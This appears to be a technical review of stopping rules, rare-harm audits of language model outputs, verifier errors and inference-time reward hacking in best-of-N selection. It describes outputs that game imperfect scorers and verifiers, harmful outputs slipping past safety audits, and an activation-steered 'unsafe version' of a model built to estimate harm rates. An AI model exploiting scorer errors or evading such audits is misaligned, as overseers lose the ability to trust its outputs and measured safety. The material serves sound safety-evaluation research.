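With one box, Pandora takes it unopened if her best alternative is worth less than the backup value b, and takes the alternative if it is worth more than the reservation value. In between, she opens the box and takes whichever is better. The two-threshold policy is a case of this in which the box is the output and the alternative is withholding it. Suppose a good output is worth 2, a harmful one is worth −100, and withholding it is worth 0. The backup value is above zero when w exceeds 0.99, so the policy releases the output unchecked. The reservation value is below zero when w is under 0.5, so the policy withholds the output. For values of w between these thresholds,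 it checks the output first.

With several different boxes, Weitzman's rule breaks down. In one of Doval's examples, a student has offers from two schools and can visit each for 0.25 before choosing:

| School | Possible values | Average | Reservation value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 0 or 3, with equal probability | 1.5 | 2.5 |

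If the student must visit a school before accepting it, visiting A first is best and gives an expected payoff of 2.56. If the student can accept a school without visiting it, visiting B first gives 2.63. The student then accepts A without a visit if B is worth 0, but if B is worth 3, visiting A is worthwhile because A might be worth 5. The student starts with B, which has the lower reservation value, to keep A as a backup.

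Doval adds a third school, C, which the student should visit first. The student should then visit B if C is worth 0, but A if C is worth 1.5. No fixed ranking of the schools produces this behaviour. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain that Weitzman's rule relies on judging each box separately. Once Pandora can either open a box or take it closed, the better action depends on what else is available. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard, although a fast algorithm can come as close to the optimum as desired.

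A simpler approach is to decide in advance which boxes to leave closed. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) shows that Pandora only needs to consider leaving one box closed or none. For each option, she treats the box left closed, if there is one, as a certain payoff equal to its average value and applies Weitzman's rule to the others. The best of these plans always achieves at least 63% of the optimal payoff, or at least 80% with two boxes. In the example with schools A and B, it achieves 98%.

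The complication matters mainly when a system chooses among different models. When the boxes are identical, as with repeated samples from one model, Doval's results imply that Pandora should never take a box unopened while at least two remain, provided that opening a box is ever worth its cost. Only the last permitted sample might be released unscored. With exponential scores of mean 1 and a scoring cost of 0.05, that sample should go out unscored if the best score so far is below about 0.33.

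## Auditing outputs for rare harms

Operators use a strong check to decide what to do with one output. They also have to decide whether a batch of outputs, a type of prompt or a whole model is safe enough to release with less checking, which depends on how often harm occurs. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that produces a million outputs a day would produce 100 harmful ones a day. An auditor can estimate the rate from a random sample, but when harm is rare, almost every audited output is clean, so the auditor needs a rule for how many clean outputs are enough.

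### How many clean outputs rule out a rare harm

Suppose an auditor checks n independent outputs and finds no harm. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

p ≈ 3/n

If n randomly sampled outputs contain no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from ln 20 ≈ 3.0. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30, as a caution when a report lists no complications. After 100 operations without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. For a language model, an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the harm rate requires about 30,000 clean outputs. Checking them at one minute each takes 500 hours.

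If the auditor finds one harmful output among the n checked, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate rises to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 47,000 outputs. The auditor can't then just extend the audit, because the 95% confidence level holds only if n was fixed in advance. A much safer model, with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, can also fail, since about a quarter of audits of 30,000 outputs would find at least one harmful output.

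The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful output. An auditor who misses 30% of them needs 43,000 clean results instead of 30,000.

Independence matters even more, because auditing 100 outputs for each of 300 prompts gives less information about rare harms than auditing 30,000 separate conversations. Suppose the model always produces harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. A sample of 300 prompts would include no harmful prompt 74% of the time, and an auditor who treated the 30,000 outputs as independent would then report an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

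### A sequential test for a batch

Auditors can also use Wald's test to decide whether to clear a batch. The two hypotheses are then harm rates for the batch instead of the status of one output. Suppose the acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, and the target for both error rates is 5%. Auditors clear the batch when the likelihood ratio in favour of the acceptable rate reaches 19, and reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19. In natural logarithms, these thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94.

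A clean output is almost equally likely under both rates, so it adds only 0.0009 to the logarithm. A harmful output is ten times as likely under the unacceptable rate, so it subtracts 2.30. Without any harmful outputs, the test clears the batch after 2.94/0.0009, or about 3,270 clean ones. Each harmful output adds about 2,560 to that number:

| Harmful outputs found | Clean outputs needed to clear the batch | The latest harmful output rejects the batch if it comes within |
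| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,270 | – |
| 1 | 5,830 | never |
| 2 | 8,380 | the first 1,840 outputs |
| 3 | 10,940 | the first 4,400 outputs |

On average, the test takes about 4,200 outputs for a batch with the acceptable rate and 2,500 for one with the unacceptable rate. It wrongly rejects 2.3% of batches with the acceptable rate and wrongly clears 5.1% of those with the unacceptable rate. The second figure is slightly over the target because Wald's thresholds are approximate.

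The test needs far fewer than 30,000 outputs because it only has to distinguish between two rates. After 3,270 clean outputs, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,090, which is just low enough to rule out the unacceptable rate but doesn't show that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000. A batch with a rate of 1 in 2,000, five times the acceptable rate, passes more than a third of the time. If 1 in 10,000 were instead the unacceptable rate and 1 in 100,000 the acceptable one, clearing a batch would take about 32,700 clean outputs, slightly more than the 3/n rule requires.

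Sequential testing saves audits by rejecting bad batches early, and it lets the auditor continue after finding a harmful output while still controlling the test's error rates. It doesn't reduce the number of audits needed to establish a low rate of harmful outputs.

Sampling saves little work when the batch is small. In a batch of 10,000 outputs, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one harmful output, and the auditor would have to check 9,500 outputs for a 95% chance of finding it.

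### What repeated sampling has found

Many safety tests draw one output per prompt, which reveals little about rare harms. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead drew 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful queries, such as a request for help with a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their bank details. The queries used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table compares the results with a single output in which the model always picks the most likely next token:

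| Model | Queries with a harmful output, single output | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of queries with a harmful output rose 6- to 60-fold. These figures come from small open models and queries that all ask for something harmful, so they don't apply to ordinary traffic on a leading commercial model.

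An AI judge decided which outputs were harmful, and its errors could explain part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless output in 10,000, about 63% of queries would get at least one flag even from a safe model. But the same judge flagged at least one output for only 17.9% of Olmo's queries, which implies a false alarm rate of at most about 2 in 100,000 on that model. Unless the judge makes far more mistakes on the other models, false alarms can't account for most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

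Small samples can also hide differences between models. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found that four models looked similar with three or fewer outputs per prompt but had clearly different failure rates with 20 to 100. In a separate calibration test with 100 outputs per prompt, the average failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0 (the setting with the least randomness) and 7.6% at temperature 1. Such an average could mean that every prompt fails occasionally or that a few prompts fail nearly always. In the latter case, an operator could block the bad prompts and audit the rest lightly.

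### Estimating small probabilities with fewer outputs

Drawing 10,000 outputs for every query is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper estimator based on importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. It works as follows:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse.
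2. Draw outputs from the unsafe version and have the judge label them.
3. Give each harmful output a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of outputs drawn.

Suppose the original model produces a harmful output once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time. If every harmful output is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, each has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 outputs from the unsafe version are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which equals the original model's true rate of 0.0001. Sampling 500 outputs from the original model instead would have only about a 5% chance of finding any harm.

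In practice, a few large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce the variation in the weights by mixing the two models' token probabilities or switching to the original model partway through an output. They choose the settings on a tenth of the queries. With 1,000 outputs per query, the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary outputs for most queries, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. The agreement is less informative for the rarest harms, because 10,000 ordinary outputs contain only about one harmful output when the rate is 1 in 10,000.

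The 3/n rule holds for any model, whereas this estimator is reliable only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harm as the original. If half of the original model's harm is of a kind the unsafe version almost never produces, most runs would underestimate the true rate by half, with no sign of the error in the data. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so a customer who only receives text can't use it.

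Clearing one query also doesn't clear other wordings of the same request, because their harm rates can differ greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries 25 times each. For Phi-4, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm probability of about 1 in a million, but one rewording had a probability of 19%.

Estimates of harm probability for many queries can help predict the highest probability among new ones. If 1% of queries have a harm probability above some level, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Angell and colleagues tested such predictions by using 30% of the reworded queries to forecast the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. However, they split the queries at random, so nearly every query in the forecast had a rewording in the data used to predict it, which won't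 be true of some queries from real users.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of rarer events. It trains an altered copy of the model to produce the event, and needs no examples of the event to start. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The events were appearances of particular tokens in text from small models, a setup chosen so that the true probabilities could be checked. With 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for the rarest events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to enforce an exact limit.

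*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original, unaltered model. The method periodically moves the sampling budget towards partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that auditors can miss a real failure if an estimate is too low, and can look in the wrong place if it is too high.

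### Predicting how soon a prompt will produce harm

An operator who receives thousands of new prompts a minute can't estimate a harm rate for each by sampling. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the risk from the prompt alone. They define the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, as the number of outputs drawn up to and including the first unsafe one. They aim to give each prompt a lower bound L such that T is at least L for about 90% of new prompts.

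Let T be the number of outputs up to and including the first unsafe one. If outputs are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, T averages 1/p. The 90% bound, a number that T reaches or exceeds with at least 90% probability, has to be much lower. For a prompt with a known p of 1 in 1,000, the average is 1,000 and the 90% bound is 106. Both definitions still make sense when outputs depend on each other, for example when an attacker adjusts each attempt after seeing the last reply.

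Most prompts produce nothing unsafe within any practical number of outputs. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while most patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt survival analysis to it. They draw 500 outputs for each training prompt and fit a model that predicts low quantiles of T. Then they calibrate these predictions on other prompts, selecting some at random and skipping the rest. For each selected prompt, they draw outputs up to a predicted quantile, subject to a cap. To correct for the skipped prompts, they weight each selected one by the inverse of its chance of selection.

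A prompt that needs many outputs uses more of the budget, so the method selects it less often. The best selection probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outputs needed. A prompt that needs 400 outputs is half as likely to be selected as one that needs 100, unless the probabilities reach their maximum of 1. The method must set these numbers before sampling starts, because budgets that depend on the outputs would invalidate the calibration.

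In a test of a small Llama model on nearly 100,000 prompts, with about 30 million outputs, the share of prompts that met their bounds stayed close to 90% at every budget. A simpler scheme that set budgets without regard to the prompt gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. An automatic toxicity classifier supplied all the labels, so the test measures how soon the classifier flags an output, which may differ from how soon a person would.

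After calibration, getting a bound for a new prompt takes one query to the prediction model and no sampling. Davidov and colleagues suggest applying stronger safety checks to prompts with low bounds and using the bounds to set usage limits. For instance, a system could run a strong check on every output if the bound is below 20, and audit one output in a hundred if it is above 1,000.

The bounds hold for 90% of prompts on average, but not necessarily for 90% of those with high bounds. Out of 10,000 prompts, 1,000 may produce an unsafe output before their bound. If the system relaxes its checks on the 2,000 prompts with the highest bounds, all 1,000 could be among them, a failure rate of 50% in that group. The bounds can therefore reasonably guide where to add checks, but they don't justify removing checks from prompts that look safe.

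### Choosing which outputs to audit

Auditors can check fewer outputs by concentrating on those a classifier flags as suspicious, provided they correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a batch of 10,000 outputs includes 200 that the classifier flags. The auditor checks each flagged output with probability 50% and each of the others with probability 1%, for about 200 checks in total. A harmful output found among the flagged ones counts as 2, and one found among the others counts as 100. On average, the weighted total equals the true number of harmful outputs.

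*CELEUS* (2026) uses this correction in a sequential procedure. A cheap model predicts the result for every item in a fixed pool, and the auditor is more likely to check items whose predictions seem uncertain. After each check, the method corrects the predicted total by the prediction's error divided by the item's chance of selection. For every possible value of the pool's average, it keeps an e-process that measures the evidence against that value. The values not yet ruled out form a confidence interval, and the audit stops when this interval is narrow enough.

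Because the evidence is anytime-valid, the auditor can check it after every label. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, used the same labels to group the items and to calculate the interval. In a simulation, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when it stopped, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

On three classification benchmarks, CELEUS needed 54–62% fewer labels than a standard e-process with uniform sampling. For example, it used 3,242 labels instead of 8,144 on a pool of 115,700 multiple-choice questions. Most of the saving remained, at 37–46%, in a version that selected items uniformly and made no predictions but kept the rest of the statistical method.

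These audits stopped when the interval was 5 percentage points wide, which is far too wide for rare harms. An interval from 0% to 5% doesn't distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 50. CELEUS also adds a margin when it generalises from the pool to future outputs, and the margin depends only on the pool's size. For 115,700 items it is 0.44 percentage points, so even labelling the whole pool could not establish a harm rate below that. A margin of 1 in 10,000 would take a pool of about 220 million. (The formula doesn't use the fact that rare events vary little, so a better one could reduce this number greatly.)

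Weighting also works poorly if the classifier misses some of the harm. Suppose it flags 20 of the 30 harmful outputs in the batch of 10,000. The auditor has a 90% chance of checking none of the 10 it missed, and would then estimate about 20 harmful outputs. In most other cases, the auditor finds one of the 10 and estimates about 120. The estimates average 30, which is correct, but hardly any audit comes close to that number.

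An auditor who wants to find harm rather than measure its rate can test the types of prompt that seem most likely to cause it. A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 could come entirely from one type of prompt that makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts and produces harmful outputs 10% of the time. If the auditor guesses that type, 30 outputs from it have about a 96% chance of including at least one harmful output.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, provide a test for auditors searching for groups of prompts on which a model performs badly. The null hypothesis is that the model performs acceptably on every group above a minimum size. At each step, the auditor can use earlier results to choose any such group, but must then pick a prompt from it at random. If an acceptable pass rate is 90% and the auditor bets that the true rate is 70%, each failure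 multiplies the evidence against the null hypothesis by 3 and each pass multiplies it by 0.78. For a group on which the model fails half the time, the evidence reaches 20, the threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, after fewer than ten outputs on average.

A model that passes such an audit may still have a weak spot the auditor didn't test. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing shows general robustness only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists.

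### Stopping an evaluation when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built optstop, a tool for evaluations that run each test item several times. *Knowing When to Stop* describes its statistical method. For each item and each group of items, the tool tracks a credible interval, the range that contains the true success rate with 97% probability according to its model. By default, it stops testing when the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide, or when more data no longer narrows it.

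In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, optstop cut the number of trials by 57–97% and changed the final score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction was smallest for mid-range scores, where results vary most. It averaged 95% for continuous scores but 73% for pass/fail scores, which provide less information per trial.

This kind of rule can stop too early when the event is rare. A long run of failures gives a narrow interval near zero, even if the next trial would have been the first success. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping is most dangerous here, because finding a single rare success can be the test's whole purpose. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be narrower than 1 percentage point.

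This protects against missing a capability that a model shows once in a few hundred attempts, but it isn't enough for much rarer harms. By the 3/n rule, about 300 clean outputs lower the upper limit on the harm rate to 1%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. The pass/fail model also can't represent a success rate below 0.25% on any item, a restriction that keeps it numerically stable. In simulations with moderate differences between items, its 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

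The extra caution applies only to low success rates, so whether it covers a rare harm depends on how the auditor scores the outputs. If harmful outputs count as successes, a rare harm gives a rate near zero and the extra caution applies. If safe outputs count as successes, the same harm gives a rate near 100%, and optstop stops as soon as it meets the ordinary 5-point target.

The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, too high to test the extra caution, but a separate analysis did test it. AISI suggests trying optstop on a completed evaluation and then in shadow mode, where the full evaluation runs while the tool records when it would have stopped. For rare harms, comparing the result at that stopping point with the full result is useful only if the full evaluation is large enough to contain such harms.

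## How scorer errors turn extra sampling into worse releases

Most stopping rules draw another sample or run another check when the evidence about an output is weak. If the scorer makes mistakes, each extra sample is also another chance for a bad output to reach the user. This happens even without an attacker and with scorers that are right most of the time.

### Passes that follow many rejections

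Suppose a system draws independent samples for one prompt until the verifier passes one. Let a be the chance that a sample is right and passes, and b the chance that it is wrong and passes. The first pass comes on attempt j and is wrong with probability

(1 − a − b)^(j − 1) · b

The probability that the first pass comes on attempt j, whether the output is right or wrong, has a + b in place of b. The share of wrong outputs among these passes is therefore b/(a + b) for every j. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) sums the expression over all attempts and gets the same ratio for a loop that retries until something passes. For a single prompt, an output that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first.

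Across many prompts it isn't, because rejections are evidence that the prompt is hard. Suppose 90% of prompts are easy and the model gets them right 80% of the time, while 10% are hard and it gets them right 1% of the time. Right answers always pass the verifier, and wrong ones pass 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 prompts:

| Attempt that passes | Outputs released on that attempt | Share of them that are wrong |
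| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 7,350 | 1.9% |
| 2nd | 1,441 | 4.4% |
| 3rd | 316 | 15% |
| 4th | 100 | 42% |
| 5th | 56 | 69% |
| 10th | 34 | 83% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. Easy prompts quickly get an answer that passes and leave the loop, so by the tenth attempt almost all the remaining prompts are hard. On hard prompts, 83% of the answers that pass are wrong. With a limit of ten attempts, the system releases 8,966 right answers and 493 wrong ones. Removing the limit adds 91 right answers and 450 wrong ones.

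Real prompts vary in difficulty much like this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B solves problems from one competition mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

A system can compensate by requiring more evidence on later attempts. In the example, adding a second verifier with the same 5% false pass rate and independent errors would cut the share of accepted outputs that are wrong from 42% to 3.5% on the fourth attempt, and from 83% to 20% on the tenth. Running the same verifier again may help much less because it can repeat its mistake.

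### How many attempts are worth making

Even when sampling is free, the system should often stop after a few attempts. Let a right release be worth 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong release −C. Another attempt is worthwhile only if an answer that passes the verifier on that attempt is more than C times as likely to be right as wrong. In the example, the best limit is four attempts if C is 1, three if C is 4, two if C is 10 and one if C is 30. If C is above about 52, the system should not use this model and verifier at all.

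Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2024 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They drew 200 programs per problem from each model, used the original tests as the verifier, and counted a program as correct if it also passed a much larger set of tests. With C at 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. When C was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

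They also fitted a model with easy and hard problems to Llama 3.1 8B. In the fit, Llama solved the easy 58% of problems 87% of the time and the rest 13% of the time, and a quarter of wrong programs passed the tests. For values of C from 0.7 to 2, the best limit was between one and three attempts. But 37% of the programs that pass on hard problems are right, so if C is below about 0.6, another attempt is always worthwhile.

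The share of wrong passes also rose at different rates across model families. With more attempts, it rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, so the best limit on attempts for those models was much higher when wrong releases did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

A newer test points the same way. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, drew up to eight solutions per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, with a verifier that compared only the final answer with a reference. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then read 300 solutions that had passed:

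| Attempts needed for a mix of passes and fails | Judged wrong by people | By a 32-billion-parameter AI judge | By a 72-billion-parameter AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

All these solutions had matched the reference answer, so the faults are in the reasoning or the reference. The top row leaves out problems on which both of the first two solutions passed, so it overstates the error rate of ordinary first attempts. With 100 solutions per group, chance could explain the increase from 28% to 35% but is unlikely to explain the rise to 49%. At best, the AI judges found about half as many faults as people did, so a system that used one as a second check would still release many of the faulty solutions.

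Stronger models can make the verifier's task harder. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval samples of Stroebl and colleagues and found that the tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A pass from a weak model can still be less trustworthy, because it writes so many more wrong programs. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passes are wrong. If it is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the share is 12%. (The reanalysis uses the same older samples, so it says nothing about current models.)

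### Where to spend the attempts

When a pass/fail verifier checks samples for a single prompt, drawing more after the first pass gains nothing, because every passing sample is equally likely to be right. Iyengar tested this stopping rule on competition programming problems, in simulations based on measured error rates. Stopping at each problem's first pass gave about the same success rate as using the whole budget, with 5–25% less compute. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points.

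A system that can leave some prompts unanswered can do better. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving on to another prompt after every failure and returning to the failed ones only when each prompt has had a turn. In the two-type example, with an endless supply of fresh prompts, trying each prompt once instead of retrying it until something passes raises the number of right answers per attempt from 0.32 to 0.72 and cuts the share of releases that are wrong from 9.4% to 1.9%.

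Meir and colleagues prove that switching to a new prompt after every failure gives the most right answers per attempt for any spread of difficulty. The proof extends to imperfect verifiers if their rates of passing wrong answers and rejecting right ones add up to less than 1. Switching suits a backlog of software bugs or the collection of training examples. A chatbot can't swap one user's question for another's, so moving on means abstaining. Once a finite backlog has only hard prompts left, passes become as unreliable as before.

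The best threshold for a scored verifier also depends on how many attempts the system is allowed. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding agent on real software bugs, an AI verifier estimated the probability that each proposed fix was right. With one attempt per bug, releasing only fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some right fixes and the agent couldn't try again. The best setting was no threshold with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter threshold with four or more. This comparison treats abstaining as no better than releasing a wrong fix, so a system where wrong releases do serious harm would need a threshold even with one attempt.

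### The winner's curse in best-of-N

In best-of-N, the highest-scoring output tends to be one that the scorer overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders each estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it, so the winner pays too much.

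A longer search can improve quality even when the scorer overrates the outputs it selects. Suppose that true quality and the scorer's error independently follow a Normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score is their sum. On average, half of any score is then error. Moving from best-of-10 to best-of-100 raises the selected output's average quality from 1.1 to 1.8, though its average score rises more, from 2.2 to 3.5.

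The outcome is different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a Normal distribution. If quality is distributed as before but the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, about one output in 900 scores above 10. Quality hardly ever exceeds 4, so nearly all of such a score must be error. Outputs that score 10 have an average quality of about 0.4, and those that score 20 only about 0.2. With Normal errors, scores this high would almost never occur, but the outputs that received them would have an average quality of 5 and 10, respectively.

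If the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, best-of-N ends up selecting for error alone as N grows, and the quality of its output falls back towards that of a single random sample. Some of the adaptive rules replace scores with ranks, but this makes no difference because the most overrated output still ranks first.

More generally, Iyengar proves that as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the accuracy of the highest-scoring outputs. A scorer's average reliability is therefore a poor guide to how well a long search will do. Weaver, for example, combines the scores of several AI judges and reward models. On one mathematics set, picking the output with the highest combined score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking at random among outputs that a judge had accepted. On graduate-level science questions, picking by Weaver's score was right only about 43% of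 the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

### Cheaper samples and higher thresholds

Even a scorer that is almost always exactly right can lead a search to select mediocre outputs. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equal true quality up to 0.95, but the 5% of outputs that score above 0.95 have a true quality of 0.5, close to the average for all outputs.

| N | Average score of the chosen output | Its average true quality |
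| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

True quality peaks at N = 7. By N = 50, most of the improvement over a single sample has disappeared, while the average score has kept rising.

Weitzman's rule has the same problem when the cost of sampling falls. For evenly spread scores, its stopping threshold, the reservation value t, solves (1 − t)²/2 = c, where c is the cost per sample. If c is 0.024, the threshold is about 0.78, and on average the system draws about 4.5 samples and releases an output with a true quality of 0.78. If c falls to 0.00125, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the system draws 20 samples on average, but every output it releases has a true quality of 0.5, because only the overrated outputs score that high.

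### One turning point, or more

Khalaf and colleagues prove that as N increases, the average true quality of the chosen output changes direction at most once. When it rises and then falls, they call the N at the peak the hacking threshold.

The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. Let u be the percentile of an output's score, from 0 to 1, and suppose its true quality is u − u^10 + u^100. Quality then rises with the score, falls near the top, and rises again among the very highest scores. Best-of-N gives an average quality of 0.55 at N = 4, 0.45 at N = 25 and 0.58 at N = 100, so the average changes direction twice as N grows, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does when a scorer is reliable except at the top.

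HedgeTune, their method for finding the hacking threshold, works in three steps:

1. Collect outputs that have both an ordinary score and a trusted one, for example from a stronger judge.
2. Convert each ordinary score to its percentile u, and let r(u) be the average trusted score at that percentile.
3. Find the N at which the average trusted score stops rising, by solving ∫ r(u)(1 + N ln u)u^(N−1) du = 0 over all percentiles.

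For the scorer that fails above 0.95, the solution rounds to 7. If the curve changes direction more than once, the equation has several solutions, and the method may return a poor one. Plotting the average trusted score over a range of N would reveal this using the same data.

### Softer selection

A system can also rely less on the top score. Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). Setting λ to zero makes every output equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune can find the best λ the same way it finds the best N.

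Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which generates a random number of samples and returns the one with the highest score. The number is 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. For a given average score, this method stays almost as close as possible to the model's usual outputs. Its KL divergence from them (a measure of the difference between two distributions) is within 0.007 of the minimum.

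However, this result is about scores and doesn't make the scorer more accurate. In the 5% example, Best-of-Poisson peaks at a true quality of 0.72, with about 7.5 samples on average. Soft best-of-N with a very large N also peaks at 0.72, while plain best-of-7 reaches 0.73. Softer selection mainly helps by protecting a system whose N is already too large.

The paper's experiments support this reading. In one, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and changed how score related to quality for the highest scores. When only the top 5% of scores were wrong, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about N = 50 onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained very small reward models on preferences from a larger one, whose scores they treated as the truth. Some of the small models produced the familiar rise and fall. For others, whose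 scores disagreed with the larger model's throughout, the best policy was to ignore the scores and return a random sample.

Soft selection helped less in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models, with N fixed at 75 and separate scores for safety and task completion. No single setting of the soft rule was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error. With ordinary best-of-N, the rule increasingly chose actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic as N grew.

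### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar outputs

Reward models tend to make their worst errors on outputs unlike those they learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore lower the score of unusual outputs. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary outputs from the language model. The network does this well for familiar outputs and badly for strange ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar an output is. The system then picks the output with the highest value of

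score − λ × prediction error

This penalty is the opposite of the optimistic margin in UCB Pandora's Box, which narrows as scores accumulate. The penalty reflects doubt about whether an individual score is right, and more sampling would not remove that doubt.

Yu, Wu and Block tested the method on outputs from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. With N = 512, the chosen answers were right this often:

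| Problem set | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty reduces the damage from a long search. But on the two lower rows, adding the reward model made results worse than picking the most familiar output alone. A smaller N would also have avoided much of the loss. At its best N, the uncorrected reward model reached 79.3% on grade-school mathematics and 17.3% on mixed reasoning, where the combined rule reached 11.0% with 512 samples.

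The network was trained only on answers to grade-school problems, so the results on the other sets suggest that its ability to detect unfamiliar answers transfers to some extent. It takes about as much compute to run as the reward model. However, it can't detect ordinary mistakes. If a model often makes the same plausible error, that error is familiar and receives little penalty, while a correct but unusual solution may be penalized and not selected.

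### Confidence that is always high

Some rules stop when the model itself reports enough confidence in its answer. This fails if the model is confident about everything. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping*, asked deepseek-v4-flash to answer 100 reasoning questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. The model could review and revise its answer, for up to three attempts in total, but the system stopped as soon as the stated confidence reached a threshold.

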